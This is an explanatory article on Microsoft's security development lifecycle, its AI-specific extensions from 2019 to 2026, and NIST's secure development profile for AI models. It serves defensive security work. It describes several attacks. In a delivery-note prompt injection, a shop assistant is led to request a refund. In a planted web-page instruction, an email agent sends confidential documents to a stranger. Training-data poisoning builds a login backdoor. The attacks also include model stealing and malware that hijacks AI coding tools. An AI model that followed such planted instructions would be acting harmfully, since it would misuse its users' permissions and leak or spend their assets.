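# The security development lifecycle for software that gives access to AI models

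## What a security development lifecycle is, and which code gives access to an AI model

A security development lifecycle (SDL) is a process that requires security work at each stage of making software, from planning to fixes after release. Microsoft's is the best known. An SDL is useful because a design flaw takes far less work to fix before anyone has written the code, and because a team with a deadline tends to put security off unless someone outside the team can delay the release.

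Model access code is any software through which a person or program can query, run, copy or change an AI model. It includes a chatbot's public interface and the script an engineer uses to move a model's files between machines. Nearly all of it is ordinary code with common flaws, and a security development lifecycle suits it about as well as it suits the code for an online shop. The model behind the code is unusual because its behaviour comes from training, so reviewers can't determine it by reading the source code.

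### From a memo to a mandatory process

At first, Microsoft had only three program managers reviewing Windows for security, according to *The Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner, 2010), a talk by the company's director of security engineering strategy. The company thought it had done better with Windows XP in 2001. Then two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread between machines running Microsoft software, and XP turned out to have a serious hole in one of its own networking features.

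On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all staff a memo that made "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority. When choosing between new features and security fixes, Gates wrote, "we need to choose security" (full text in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security*, 2002). That year Microsoft gave most of its developers a month of training in secure programming, and work on Windows Server 2003 nearly stopped during the training, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003).

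The training led into "security pushes", in which whole product teams dropped other work to analyse threats, review code and run tests. In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner and Howard (2005) conceded that the work done in these short pushes should have been spread across the whole project. The timing was accidental, since the products happened to be nearly finished when the decision came. But the pushes achieved enough for Lipner's group to ask for a permanent process. Lipner recalls in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that the leadership approved it in 2004. The SDL became company policy that year, though Lipner described the first version as "pretty rough".

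The policy covered any software that handles personal or sensitive information, that organisations use, or that connects to a network. Michael Howard, Lipner's co-author, said in an interview for *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) that this included about 90 percent of shipped products. Games for very young children were exempt, but even they could not affect the operating system's security. Almost any code that gives access to a model would meet at least one of the three criteria.

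### What each stage requires

*Simplified Implementation of the Microsoft SDL* (Microsoft, 2010) set out sixteen required activities for organisations that wanted to copy the process. The first is **training**, with everyone in a technical role taking at least one security class a year. In *How Do They Do It?*, a guide for outside developers, Howard complained that universities taught how firewalls and ciphers work but not how to build secure software, so graduates arrived believing they knew something they did not.

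In the **requirements** stage, the team gets a security advisor from outside the team. They decide which parts of the product need threat models, which need outside testers, and what the "bug bar" will be. A bug bar is a table that sets how severe each kind of flaw is and which kinds block a release. According to a separate Microsoft article (2010), the team rates a flaw by the type of threat, who could exploit it, and how long the effect would last. A flaw that lets an anonymous user freeze a server until someone restarts it by hand ranks above one that lets a logged-in user slow it for a few seconds.

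The scale's four levels are Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. For servers, Microsoft reserves Critical for flaws that a worm could use or that let an attacker take control of the machine in a way its owner can't avoid. One of its examples of a Moderate flaw lets strangers temporarily tie up a server by opening sessions and never closing them. A typical bar allows no known Critical or Important flaws at release, and nobody may relax the bar once the team has set it.

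The **design** phase produces a threat model, a structured account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, how, and what will stop them. Howard's rule was that the design is unfinished until the threat model exists, and the Microsoft security team that ran the early SDL ranked threat modeling above all other activities. Lipner and Howard pointed out that bug counts understate its value because they don't include the flaws it kept out of the code.

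The work usually begins with a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties and the data moving between them. The team then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust, such as where the public internet meets a company's own server. Each data flow that crosses a boundary needs some kind of check there.

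Then the team goes through the drawing with STRIDE, a checklist that takes its name from the initials of six threat types:

- spoofing: pretending to be another user or machine
- tampering: changing data or code without permission
- repudiation: denying an action that nobody can then prove
- information disclosure: reading what one should not
- denial of service: keeping legitimate users out
- elevation of privilege: gaining powers beyond those granted

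Some threats are typical of particular parts of the diagram, such as information disclosure from a data store. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reported that earlier trials found STRIDE easy to learn and that it has become the usual baseline, but that it takes a lot of expert time and analysts who use it still miss threats. The design stage also requires the team to reduce the "attack surface", mostly by switching off features that few people use and running the rest with as few privileges as possible.

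During **implementation**, developers use approved compilers, avoid banned functions and run static analysis, in which a program scans the source code without running it and looks for patterns known to cause problems, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Static analysis can handle very large programs but misses some flaws, so in 2005 Microsoft also required people to read the code. The simplified 2010 version of the process made this manual review optional. In its current description of the process, Microsoft requires someone other than the author to review the code.

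**Verification** tests the program as it runs. The typical technique is fuzzing, which involves corrupting valid input, feeding it to the program and watching for a crash. Howard's examples include swapping random bytes in a file and making a number in it far too large. Because someone has to build or configure the fuzzer for each file format and network protocol, it often catches errors that static analysis misses. Fuzzing also runs for a limited time, so a run without a crash is only weak evidence that the program has no errors. The team also revisits its threat model at this stage, since finished programs tend to differ from their designs.

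In penetration testing, skilled people imitate an attacker and try to find a way into the software. Lipner and Howard gave it a modest role. They argued that if testers find many flaws just before release, the earlier stages have failed and the team should redo them, because patching only those flaws leaves their causes in place. Red teaming is broader, with people or programs acting as attackers against the whole system, including its configuration, connected services and operators.

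Before **release**, a product goes through a Final Security Review. In the 2005 version, a central security team carried it out two to six months before completion. The reviewers looked again at bugs that the product team had dismissed as harmless and checked the product against flaws newly found in similar software. The 2010 rules allow three results: the product passes, it passes with exceptions that the team must log and correct in the next version, or the advisor refuses approval and the product cannot ship. If the advisor refuses, the team either does the missing work or takes the matter to executive management "for a decision", so senior managers can lift the block. When asked why the SDL had succeeded at Microsoft, Howard named executive support first.

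The release also needs an emergency plan, with people who can make decisions at any hour. Microsoft now releases each new build in stages, first to the team that made it, then to all employees, then to customers who opted for early versions, and finally to everyone.

**Response** covers flaws that people still find. Microsoft's staff fix the flaw and write a post-mortem on which test or tool could have caught it and whether the training should change. Microsoft then includes the answers in the next edition of the SDL.

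This process was originally a schedule for boxed software. By 2010 Lipner was describing a variant for teams that work in short cycles, with some duties required in every cycle and others only once. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that its online services change daily or several times a day, so it measures their security continually. Other bodies have published similar lists, including the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) from the US standards institute NIST.

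### The early evidence

Windows Server 2003 was the first Microsoft operating system developed using large parts of the security development lifecycle, none of which was used for its predecessor, Windows 2000. Lipner and Howard compared how many critical or important security bulletins Microsoft issued in the first year after each release. Naraine, reporting on their paper, gave the counts as 62 for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61 percent.

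The paper called it "premature" to draw conclusive claims from this and noted that the samples were small. In his guide for developers from the same year, however, Howard answered the question of whether the SDL works with "a resounding Yes!" and cited 50 to 60 percent fewer security defects.

One reason to side with the paper is that the number of serious bulletins depends on who counts them. In April 2004 Gates told customers that serious bulletins in the first 320 days had fallen from 40 for Windows 2000 to 9 for Windows Server 2003. *Windows Server 2003 security questioned* (Rossi, 2004) reports that Joe Wilcox, an analyst at Jupiter Research, found 28 and 15 for the same period. The drop is 78 percent on Gates's figures and 46 percent on Wilcox's. Microsoft's own numbers are also hard to reconcile. Its count for Windows Server 2003 rose from 9 in 320 days to 24 in a year, so either 15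 more serious bulletins came out in the last six weeks or what was being counted changed. In an interview that Microsoft (2005) published that November, Howard gave the improvement as 63 percent fewer "vulnerabilities", which isn't directly comparable because one bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities.

Christey and Martin, who both kept large public databases of software flaws, call this problem abstraction bias in *Buying Into the Bias* (2013). One database files ten flaws under a single entry and another makes ten entries, so the difference in their totals reflects how they group flaws. They also describe how much the totals depend on who is looking for flaws. In August 2008, a single researcher with a simple method produced a visible spike in the ten-year record for one type of flaw. A bulletin records a flaw that somebody found and reported, and nobody knows whether outsiders searched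 the two versions of Windows equally hard.

The severity ratings are a further weakness. Windows 2000 came out before Microsoft had its four-level scale, so the company rated the old bulletins retroactively. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) defended this as "an objective analysis" under the same rules for both products. It may well have been objective, but Microsoft made both products, decided which flaws deserved a bulletin, graded them, and had an interest in the result. Windows Server 2003 also went through a hurried security push near the end of its development, so even a perfect count would be weak evidence about a lifecycle that starts with the first plans.

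Lipner and Howard briefly mentioned a better test. Microsoft took flaws that outside researchers had reported in older versions of Windows and checked whether the changes planned for Windows XP Service Pack 2 would have stopped them. The changes would have stopped a "significant number", but the paper gave no figure. Unlike the bulletin counts, this test holds the flaws constant and varies only the software. The evidence makes some improvement likely, since even the critic's count fell by nearly half, but it doesn't show how much of that improvement the process caused.

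### A small system with a model in it

Microsoft now lists AI applications among the software its SDL covers, and it has added guidance for threats such as malicious prompts and misused tools, as described in Technology Record's *Microsoft’s expanded SDL aims to advance ‘trustworthy AI’ as threats evolve*. To see where such threats arise, suppose an online shop gives its support staff an assistant that answers questions about orders. The assistant has five parts.

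The client is a page in the employee's browser. It sends each question to the gateway, a program that checks identity, applies limits and keeps logs. The gateway passes the question to the model server, which runs the model. The model consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine its output for a given input. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* describes how training adjusts these numbers until the model's predictions come close to the desired ones. The weights are stored as files in a weights store, and the model server loads them when it starts. Running the trained model on an input to get an output is called inference.

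The fifth part is a tool, a small program that can look up an order and issue a refund. The model can only produce text, so when a question requires an order record, it outputs the tool's name and the order number in an agreed format. Ordinary code on the model server recognises the format and calls the tool. The code then adds the tool's result to the text so far and runs the model again to get an answer for the employee.

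A data-flow diagram of this system shows the employee as the outside party; the gateway, model server and tool as processes; and the weights store and order database as data stores. Four trust boundaries matter most.

| Trust boundary | What crosses it | What can go wrong | What should guard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client and gateway | Questions arriving over the internet | A stranger with a stolen password poses as staff, or floods the service | Identity checks, limits on use, logs |
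| Gateway and model server | Questions the gateway has approved | Someone on the internal network reaches the model server directly and skips every check | A server that accepts requests only from the gateway |
| Weights store and model server | The weights | Someone copies the files, or swaps them for altered ones | Read-only access, very few human accounts, a signature on each file |
| Model server and tool | Tool requests going out, order records coming back | The model's output sets off a refund that nobody approved | Limits built into the tool itself |

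The third boundary has no close match in an ordinary web shop. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, with no gateway in front of it. Loading a model from an outside source is also risky. Google's primer notes that some file formats store program code along with the numbers, and loading a model in one of these formats can run that code.

A developer who knows web security would recognise most of the table. Static analysis, code review and fuzzing all apply to the gateway, the tool and the loading code, but the fourth row is harder.

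### Instructions and data in one text

A language model takes in a single sequence of text. In the shop's assistant, that sequence contains the developers' standing instructions, the employee's question and whatever the tool has fetched from the order database. Markers usually show where each part begins and ends, but they are part of the sequence too. Models learn during training to follow the markers, and good models do so consistently, but this is never guaranteed because no code enforces it.

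Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, a standard topic in Microsoft's 2010 training list, an attacker types part of a database command into a form, and a poorly written program inserts it into its own command. Programs can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

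Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It ranks first on the list of ten security risks for language model applications kept by OWASP, a software security foundation. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used this list as their standard. The attacker may be the person typing the question, but in the shop, the harder case is a customer who writes instructions to the assistant in the delivery note of an order. When an employee asks for a summary of that order days later, the tool fetches the record and adds it, including the note, to the model's input. The model may then output a request for a refund.

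Every check in the table's first three rows worked: the employee was genuine, the gateway approved the question, and the weights were untouched. The customer never sent anything to the model server, but the customer's text still took effect with the employee's permissions, which STRIDE calls elevation of privilege. A team could easily overlook this on the diagram because the arrow from the order database starts inside the company and looks safe.

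It is prudent to treat a model's output as no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy text in its input. Filters that search the input for suspicious wording help somewhat, but an attacker can phrase the same instruction in many ways. A stronger defence is to make the refund tool wait until the employee confirms the amount on a screen that the model cannot write to. This check takes a few lines of ordinary code that a reviewer can read.

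## Microsoft's changes to its own lifecycle for AI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft started adapting the SDL to machine learning in 2019, when the typical commercial model was a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate email. Its early advice on the code around a model applies almost unchanged to the shop's assistant, but its early list of attacks on the model itself is now outdated because it doesn't include prompt injection. Microsoft has since moved away from fixed lists, and engineers who want requirements they can test have some reason to object.

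### The 2019 questions and severities

In November 2019 a Microsoft working group published *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a supplement to the threat modelling that the SDL already required. The group wanted security engineers and data scientists to be able to review a design together without learning each other's field.

The biggest change was to the trust boundaries. An ordinary data-flow diagram tends to put a company's own data on the trusted side. Marshall and colleagues told reviewers to assume that an attacker had already compromised the training data and its supplier. They considered data poisoning (tampering with training data) the greatest security threat in machine learning, because there were no standard ways to detect it and many models learned from unvetted public data.

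Most of the review consists of questions. Some are about the training data, such as how the team would notice tampering and whether it could go back to an earlier version of the model. Others are about model access code:

- Which customers and partners can call the model's interface, and can the team cut one of them off quickly?
- Could a customer build a product on top of the interface and use it to harm people?
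- Does the model return raw confidence scores, or anything else that someone could record and use to copy it?
- For each way of querying the model, could someone use it to extract training data or work out how the model functions?
- If the model's outputs were wrong but caused no error reports, how would anyone know?

Marshall and colleagues asked about customers and partners because many attacks begin with legitimate access to a model's interface. A gateway that only checks passwords will admit a paying customer who sends millions of queries to copy the model, so the team also needs usage limits, logs and a fast way to close an account.

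The guidance then covers eleven threats. For each, Marshall and colleagues gave a parallel from ordinary software security and, with one exception, a severity on the bug bar's scale. They rated poisoning that makes a model misjudge chosen examples as Critical, the top rating, and compared it to an attacker secretly controlling a machine on the company's network. They rated poisoning that only ruins the data as Important and compared it to a denial-of-service attack on a valuable system. They also rated as Critical tampering with a shared model that other teams download and adapt, and shining a coloured light on a stop sign so that a self-driving car fails to see it.

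These parallels let an engineer who has never trained a model compare an unfamiliar flaw to a familiar one, though the fit is sometimes poor. For model stealing, in which someone sends enough queries to build a working copy, the suggested parallel ends in a question mark. The remedies are ordinary interface design measures, namely returning no more detail than honest users need and rounding the confidence scores.

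The eleventh threat is an ordinary flaw, such as a buffer overflow, in the software beneath the model. Marshall and colleagues thought this software was still easier to attack than the model and told teams to apply the existing SDL to it.

Marshall and colleagues also wrote an AI supplement to the bug bar, which covers only deliberate attacks that would lead to a security incident or a fix. They said both texts would change as the threats changed. *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, welcomed Microsoft's work but called for names and version numbers so that people could discuss such models precisely. Microsoft's current AI bug bar still has no date or version number, so a team can't easily show which edition it used.

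### Twelve gaps in 2020

A few months later, Siva Kumar, Nyström and six of their colleagues at Microsoft (2020) reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning* on interviews at 28 organisations. At each organisation, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person in small firms.

Only five of the organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. The sample should have been better prepared than most, since 18 of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, 22 worked in sensitive fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, and all knew the SDL. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine learning systems. The paper's introduction gives a different figure, 25 of 28, for those without the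 right tools. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and was more worried about phishing and malware.

When the interviewers asked which single attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning and six chose model stealing. None chose an attack on the supply chain or on the software that the model depends on. Each could name only one attack, so this doesn't prove indifference to the others, but other answers also suggest it. Many security analysts assumed that the popular machine learning libraries already resisted attacks on models because large companies had released them. Organisations that rented a model expected the provider to have protected it against such attacks.

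These figures are now old, and the sample left out startups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. A newer user study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), cites similar findings by Boenisch and colleagues, who interviewed 72 participants and found low awareness of security threats because working features took priority.

The more lasting part of the 2020 paper is its list of twelve places where the SDL had no good equivalent for machine learning. Five arise during development, three before deployment and four when a system is under attack. For instance, hardly any static analysis tools covered attacks on models, and there was no agreed way to score the severity of a flaw in a model. Some machine learning systems kept no logs, and security staff could not make good use of the logs that did exist. Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed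 that a team run the attacks it fears most and check that someone can trace each one from the logs.

Another gap was how to repair a model. Microsoft suspended its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users corrupted it, but a company can't as easily withdraw a model that runs on customers' own devices. Retraining is also uncertain, because the team must show that the new model performs as well as the old one and no longer has the same weakness.

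Siva Kumar and colleagues thought coding rules could not provide strong guarantees. As a modest first step, they asked for examples of code that complies with good practice and code that does not.

### New severities and a new requirement

Microsoft worked on some of these gaps over the next three years. In December 2021, it released a framework for auditing the security of AI systems and updated Counterfit, its free tool for testing them (Microsoft, 2021). Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) dealt with scoring by adding categories of AI flaw to the bug bar. In the current edition, Microsoft sets severity mostly by what the attacker gains and how confidential the data is.

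| Flaw | Severity in 2019 | Current severity |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model by querying it | Important for security-sensitive models, otherwise Moderate | Critical if the model is confidential, Important if "general", Low if public |
| Recovering training data from a model | Important, or Critical if the data is sensitive or personal | Important if the data is confidential, Moderate if "general", Low if public |
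| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | None: a matter for privacy staff | Moderate if the data is confidential, otherwise Low |
| Prompt injection that takes another user's data or uses that user's privileges | Not listed | Critical if the user need do nothing, Important if the user must click something |

The highest possible rating for copying a model has risen, while the highest possible rating for recovering training data has fallen. A plausible reason is that large models have become much more expensive to train and so more valuable to steal.

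The model theft entry covers only copying through the model's normal outputs. If someone downloads the weights from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft rates the flaw under its ordinary rules for information disclosure. The older bug bar still covers much of what can go wrong in model access code. Microsoft does not consider it a vulnerability if a user extracts the developers' standing instructions to the model, so developers should never put passwords in them.

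Reviewers can still disagree about how to rate an attack on the new scale. In the delivery-note attack on the shop's assistant, the employee clicks on nothing that the customer sent, which suggests a rating of Critical. But the refund happens only after the employee asks for a summary, and a reviewer could count that request as user interaction and rate the attack Important.

In a statement submitted for the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023, Microsoft wrote that it had updated the SDL's threat modelling requirement "to explicitly account for our ongoing learnings about unique AI threats". The 2019 text had been a reference for design reviews. By 2023, considering AI threats was part of a requirement that applied to every Microsoft product, and central engineering teams and the chief information security officer's staff monitored compliance. Microsoft did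 not publish the requirement, so outsiders can't tell whether product teams must answer the 2019 questions in writing or merely discuss them.

The statement's section on security controls applies more directly to model access code. The SDL's rules on protection, detection and response also cover AI systems, which means strict identity checks, monitoring for outside attackers and disloyal staff, and regular simulations of possible attack paths. Microsoft encrypts weights in storage and in transit "where applicable" and applies stricter controls to highly capable models.

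In the shop's diagram, this encryption would protect the weights in the weights store and on their way to the model server. It would not normally protect them inside the server, which has to decrypt them to run the model, so whoever controls the server can copy them. Microsoft's stricter controls may address this, but the company didn't describe them.

Microsoft had also linked the SDL to its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules on matters such as fairness and transparency, so that the findings of each process would reach the other. It had begun to pay outsiders up to $15,000 for reports of AI flaws, compared with up to $250,000 for flaws in its software platforms.

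### SDL for AI

On 3 February 2026 Microsoft announced "SDL for AI", an expansion of its whole security development lifecycle. Yonatan Zunger, a deputy chief information security officer, wrote the announcement, much of which explains why AI strains the old lifecycle.

The main reason is that AI systems "collapse" trust boundaries by mixing text from prompts, plugins, retrieved documents, stored memories and outside interfaces. This mixing lets in an attacker's instructions and defeats rules about who may see what. If code puts a confidential file and a public web page into the same input, the answer doesn't show which sentences came from which source.

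This is accurate for the text a model reads but too broad for the whole system. In the shop, the gateway still separates the internet from the model server, and the refund tool can still enforce its own limits. A team that believed all its boundaries were gone might neglect the ones that ordinary code can still enforce.

The same input can also produce different outputs, so reviewers can't define safe input and predict the result as they would for a web form. Text cached in memory can leak to the wrong person or carry an attacker's instructions into later sessions. Microsoft wants teams to guard training data and weights as closely as source code. In its example, an attacker poisons the training data of a face-recognition login system so that it always accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle, and anyone with the picture can then log in. The 2019 guidance already covered this kind of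 attack.

The last two reasons are organisational. New models and tools arrive faster than the old review process can handle, and some risks start in business procedures or screen design, which the SDL used to leave to other departments. For example, if the shop's confirmation screen shows the amount of a refund but not the recipient, an employee could approve a payment to the wrong person even though the code works as written.

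Microsoft named six areas for new guidance and promised details "in the coming months":

- threat modelling for AI
- observability, which means recording enough of a system's behaviour for people to understand it later
- protection of the memory that AI systems keep between sessions
- identities and access rights for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools
- model publishing, meaning a process for releasing and managing models
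- shutdown mechanisms that stop a system safely when something goes wrong

### What has appeared since February

Microsoft published its advice on threat modelling the same month. A team starts by identifying what it must protect, including less tangible things such as users' trust. It then maps the system as it really runs, especially the code that assembles the model's input from instructions, memory and retrieved data. Microsoft calls this assembly "a first-class security boundary". In the shop, the customer's delivery note joined the developers' instructions at this point. The team also writes down what the system must never do, such as pay a refund that no employee has confirmed.

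Microsoft advises teams to rank risks by impact alone, rather than by the common measure of impact multiplied by likelihood, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. Likelihood then determines the response, with people handling rare failures and automatic controls handling frequent ones.

The example isn't a strong reason to distrust likelihood. With five billion interactions a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens 5,000 times a day, and a team would see this if it also multiplied the likelihood by the number of interactions. A better reason is that attackers don't choose inputs at random. They keep trying until they find one that works, then reuse it.

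Microsoft later condensed the advice into *Complete AI threat modeling*, an entry in its library of security patterns. The entry makes five recommendations, including giving tools as few privileges as possible and requiring confirmation for risky actions. It acknowledges drawbacks, including slower responses and more work for the people who approve actions. For advice on separating untrusted input from a model's instructions, it refers engineers to the 2019 guidance, though that guidance has no section on prompt injection. One of its measures of success is that teams identify AI risks early and pair them with clear mitigations, but two reviewers could easily disagree on whether a project had done so.

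The most concrete piece, a March 2026 Microsoft article on observability, gives the example of an email agent that asks a research agent to look something up. The research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes the text back, and the email agent then sends confidential documents to a stranger. Conventional monitoring would not raise an alarm, because it tracks speed and errors, and every program ran quickly and without error.

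To detect such an event, the team has to log each part of the model's input with its source and how much the system trusts that source. It also logs the model's responses, the tools called, their exact arguments and the permissions in force. All records from a conversation should share one identifier, since some attacks span many turns that each look harmless. The team uses these records to work out what normal activity looks like, such as how often an agent calls each tool, and sets alerts for departures from it.

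Microsoft wants all this in a company's development standards from the design stage onwards and says it "should be a release requirement". It adds that a system "may not be ready for production" if the team can't reconstruct what an agent did. A companion entry in the pattern library, *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems*, proposes tracking three percentages, without setting a minimum for any of them: the share of AI systems that send out logs, the share of releases that went through a standard set of evaluations, and the share of known abuse scenarios that the logs would reveal.

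Even so, a team could turn this into a test. For the shop, a tester would plant a harmless instruction in a dummy order, ask the assistant for a summary, and give a colleague only the logs. The system passes if the colleague can tell from the logs which record held the instruction and which tool requests followed. Microsoft suggests that security testers check whether logs allow this kind of reconstruction, and Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed much the same in 2020.

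Detailed logs contain users' questions and the company's documents, so they form a new data store that needs protection and should appear on the data-flow diagram. Microsoft recommends encryption, access controls and agreed limits on what to keep. Several of the tools it recommends are its own products, but the record format, OpenTelemetry, is an open standard.

In its pattern for memory safety, Microsoft tells teams to block harmful data before an agent stores it, keep the memories of different users and agents apart, and scan a stored memory for hidden instructions before it goes back into the model's input. In June, Microsoft (2026) described an audit record that shows security staff when an agent's memory changes.

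The clearest statement on agent identity is in a summary of the company's *Digital Defense Report 2026* on Microsoft's *security development lifecycle (sdl)* community page. According to the summary, each agent must have its own identity, rather than an employee's, and a named person who is accountable for it. The report also treats the time taken to cut off a compromised agent as a metric. If the shop's assistant had used its own account without permission to issue refunds, the instructions in the delivery note would have achieved much less.

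Microsoft has published less guidance on the other two areas, model publishing and shutdown. The closest it has come on model publishing is a white paper, written with the chipmaker NVIDIA, on the risks of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The paper is for companies that deploy such models, whereas the February announcement had promised a process for releasing and managing them. By early December 2026, Microsoft does not appear to have published dedicated guidance on shutdown, ten months after the announcement and six years after its researchers used Tay to explain why switching a model off can be hard.

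### Code written with AI help

The SDL also has to govern code that developers write with AI tools, including code that gives access to models. Tony Rice, a security manager at Microsoft, explained the company's approach in an undated video, and Microsoft published the video's main points. The company keeps a full inventory of its development assets, because automatic checks can't cover assets that aren't listed. It automates as many controls as it can, builds them into developers' daily work, and measures progress against its security requirements. Human reviewers concentrate on the most critical systems.

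None of this is specific to AI, and it doesn't need to be, because a buffer overflow is equally dangerous whether a person or an AI model wrote it. But AI increases the amount of code. At its developer conference in June, Microsoft (2026) acknowledged that AI speeds up development and introduces insecure code, and that security teams struggle to keep up. In response, the company is adding more checks to the tools developers already use. It is also making AI models that search for flaws part of the process, though Microsoft (2026) says human developers remain involved to keep fixes correct.

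Microsoft's *Advance Zero Trust for AI* (2026) added 91 development security tasks to a planning workshop for customers. Four of them deal directly with AI-assisted development: rules for the code, a list of approved AI tools, data protection, and checks on the machine learning supply chain. The list of approved tools matters because a coding assistant is model access code and often runs with the developer's permissions. According to the summary of the *Digital Defense Report*, malware called "s1ngularity" took over AI command-line tools on developers' machines, used them to search for passwords and keys, and leaked about 2,000 secrets from 225 victims.

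AI help also weakens the SDL's rule that a second person reviews the code, because review works best when the author has already thought the code through. When a model writes the code, the developer who asked for it may have only skimmed it, and the reviewer may be the first person to read it closely. Rice's advice to save human reviews for critical systems makes sense when there is too much code to read, but it then matters a lot which systems count as critical. A gateway or the program that loads the weights should be among them.

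### Principles and testable requirements

In February Microsoft described the SDL as "a way of working, not a checklist". Its announcement offers little help to an engineer deciding whether a gateway is ready to ship. The six "pillars" it describes include research, enablement and continuous improvement, and none is a test that a gateway can pass or fail. Microsoft wrote that good policies show engineers clear examples of what "good" looks like, but it gave none. Its own researchers had asked for such examples in 2020.

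Some Microsoft staff have argued for firmer criteria. Daniel Moore, a principal security assurance engineer there, said in a case study by the testing company NetSPI that without "structured criteria" testers can't establish the scope of their work, the severity of what they find or the quality of their coverage. NetSPI published the case study to advertise its services, but Moore's point is sound. In August, InfoQ (2026) reported on a Microsoft blog post which argued that an AI policy counts as governance only when a company can prove from its running systems that they follow it.

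Microsoft replies that teams tick off lists mechanically, and that AI systems vary too much for one set of rules to fit them all. Its own record is the best support for this, because a team that had worked through all eleven threats from 2019 would have been unprepared for prompt injection, which Microsoft now rates as Critical in its worst form. Variable output is also a difficulty, because a model that refuses a malicious request once may comply the next time.

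These are good arguments against relying on a fixed list of attacks, but they mostly don't apply to fixed requirements for the code around the model. For example, one rule is that the refund tool rejects any request without an employee's confirmation. A tester can check this by sending requests straight to the tool, without the model, and will get the same result every time. The rule also holds against attacks nobody has thought of yet, as long as the attacker can't forge the confirmation. A team could write equally firm rules that the model server must refuse connections from anything but the gateway, or that closing an account must end its access within five minutes. If a requirement depends on the model's output, the team can set a maximum failure rate over a stated number of trials.

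The original SDL allowed both approaches, since it combined fixed duties for everyone with a separate threat model for each product. Microsoft's internal rules for AI may well be stricter than its public ones. The March article on observability comes close to setting a testable requirement.

There is also little public evidence on whether the changes work. In 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues cited evidence for the original SDL: reported vulnerabilities fell 45 percent from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and 91 percent between two versions of Microsoft's database software. These counts have the same weaknesses as those for Windows Server 2003. Microsoft's announcement of SDL for AI and its follow-up articles on threat modelling and observability contain no before-and-after figures.

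## The NIST secure development profile for AI models

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) gives engineers numbered requirements, and in July 2024 NIST added a supplement for AI models. The supplement is most specific about who may access a model's weights and training data. It does not cover operating a live service, and companies are not required to follow it.

### The framework and its profiles

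NIST published the first SSDF in April 2020 and version 1.1 in February 2022. It took the practices from existing guides, including Microsoft's SDL, and sorted them into four groups:

- Prepare the Organization (PO): security requirements, roles, training, tools and protected environments for development
- Protect the Software (PS): guarding code against theft and tampering, and letting customers check that a release is genuine
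- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW): design, threat modelling, coding, review, testing and safe default settings
- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV): finding flaws after release, fixing them and tracing their causes

Each group contains practices, and each practice contains tasks, so PS.1.1 is the first task of the first practice in the second group. Under each task, NIST lists optional examples and points to the matching parts of other standards. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft of the next edition, explains that the framework sets outcomes and leaves the choice of tools open, so that an organisation of any size can use it. This flexibility also means that the SSDF has no equivalent of Microsoft's security advisor, who can refuse to let a product ship. A company that wants such a check before release has to define its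 own criteria under PO.4.1.

A community profile adapts the framework to one kind of software. According to NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page, a profile can add recommendations, notes and references to the existing tasks, and people should use it with the SSDF. The page, last updated in April 2026, lists no profiles from anyone but NIST.

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is NIST's secure development profile for AI, numbered SP 800-218A. NIST produced it because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told it to. A "dual-use foundation model" is, roughly, a very large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. The profile is for companies that make models, companies that build software around them, and buyers.

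Booth and colleagues label each addition R for something an organisation should do, C for something it should consider doing, or N for a note. PS.1.1.R4, for example, is the fourth recommendation under PS.1.1. The labels matter when a team disagrees with an auditor, because the team can decline a C after considering it.

### Six new tasks

The profile has 48 tasks. Of the 42 that come from the SSDF, 32 gain at least one addition about AI and ten gain none. The other six are new:

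- PO.5.3: continuously monitor how software behaves in development environments, to catch suspicious activity
- PS.1.2: protect the data for training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning a model from unauthorised access and changes
- PS.1.3: protect weights and configuration parameters in the same way
- PW.3.1: check data for poisoning, bias, sameness and tampering before using it
- PW.3.2: track where data came from, and record which data has no known origin
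- PW.3.3: put adversarial samples, inputs designed to make a model fail, into the training and test data

Five of the six concern data or weights, the parts of a model that differ most from ordinary software. A team can keep every version of the source code that defines a model and rebuild it exactly, but the final weights exist only after training, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet track everything that went into them. They tell organisations to apply secure practices wherever they can and to document what those practices don't cover.

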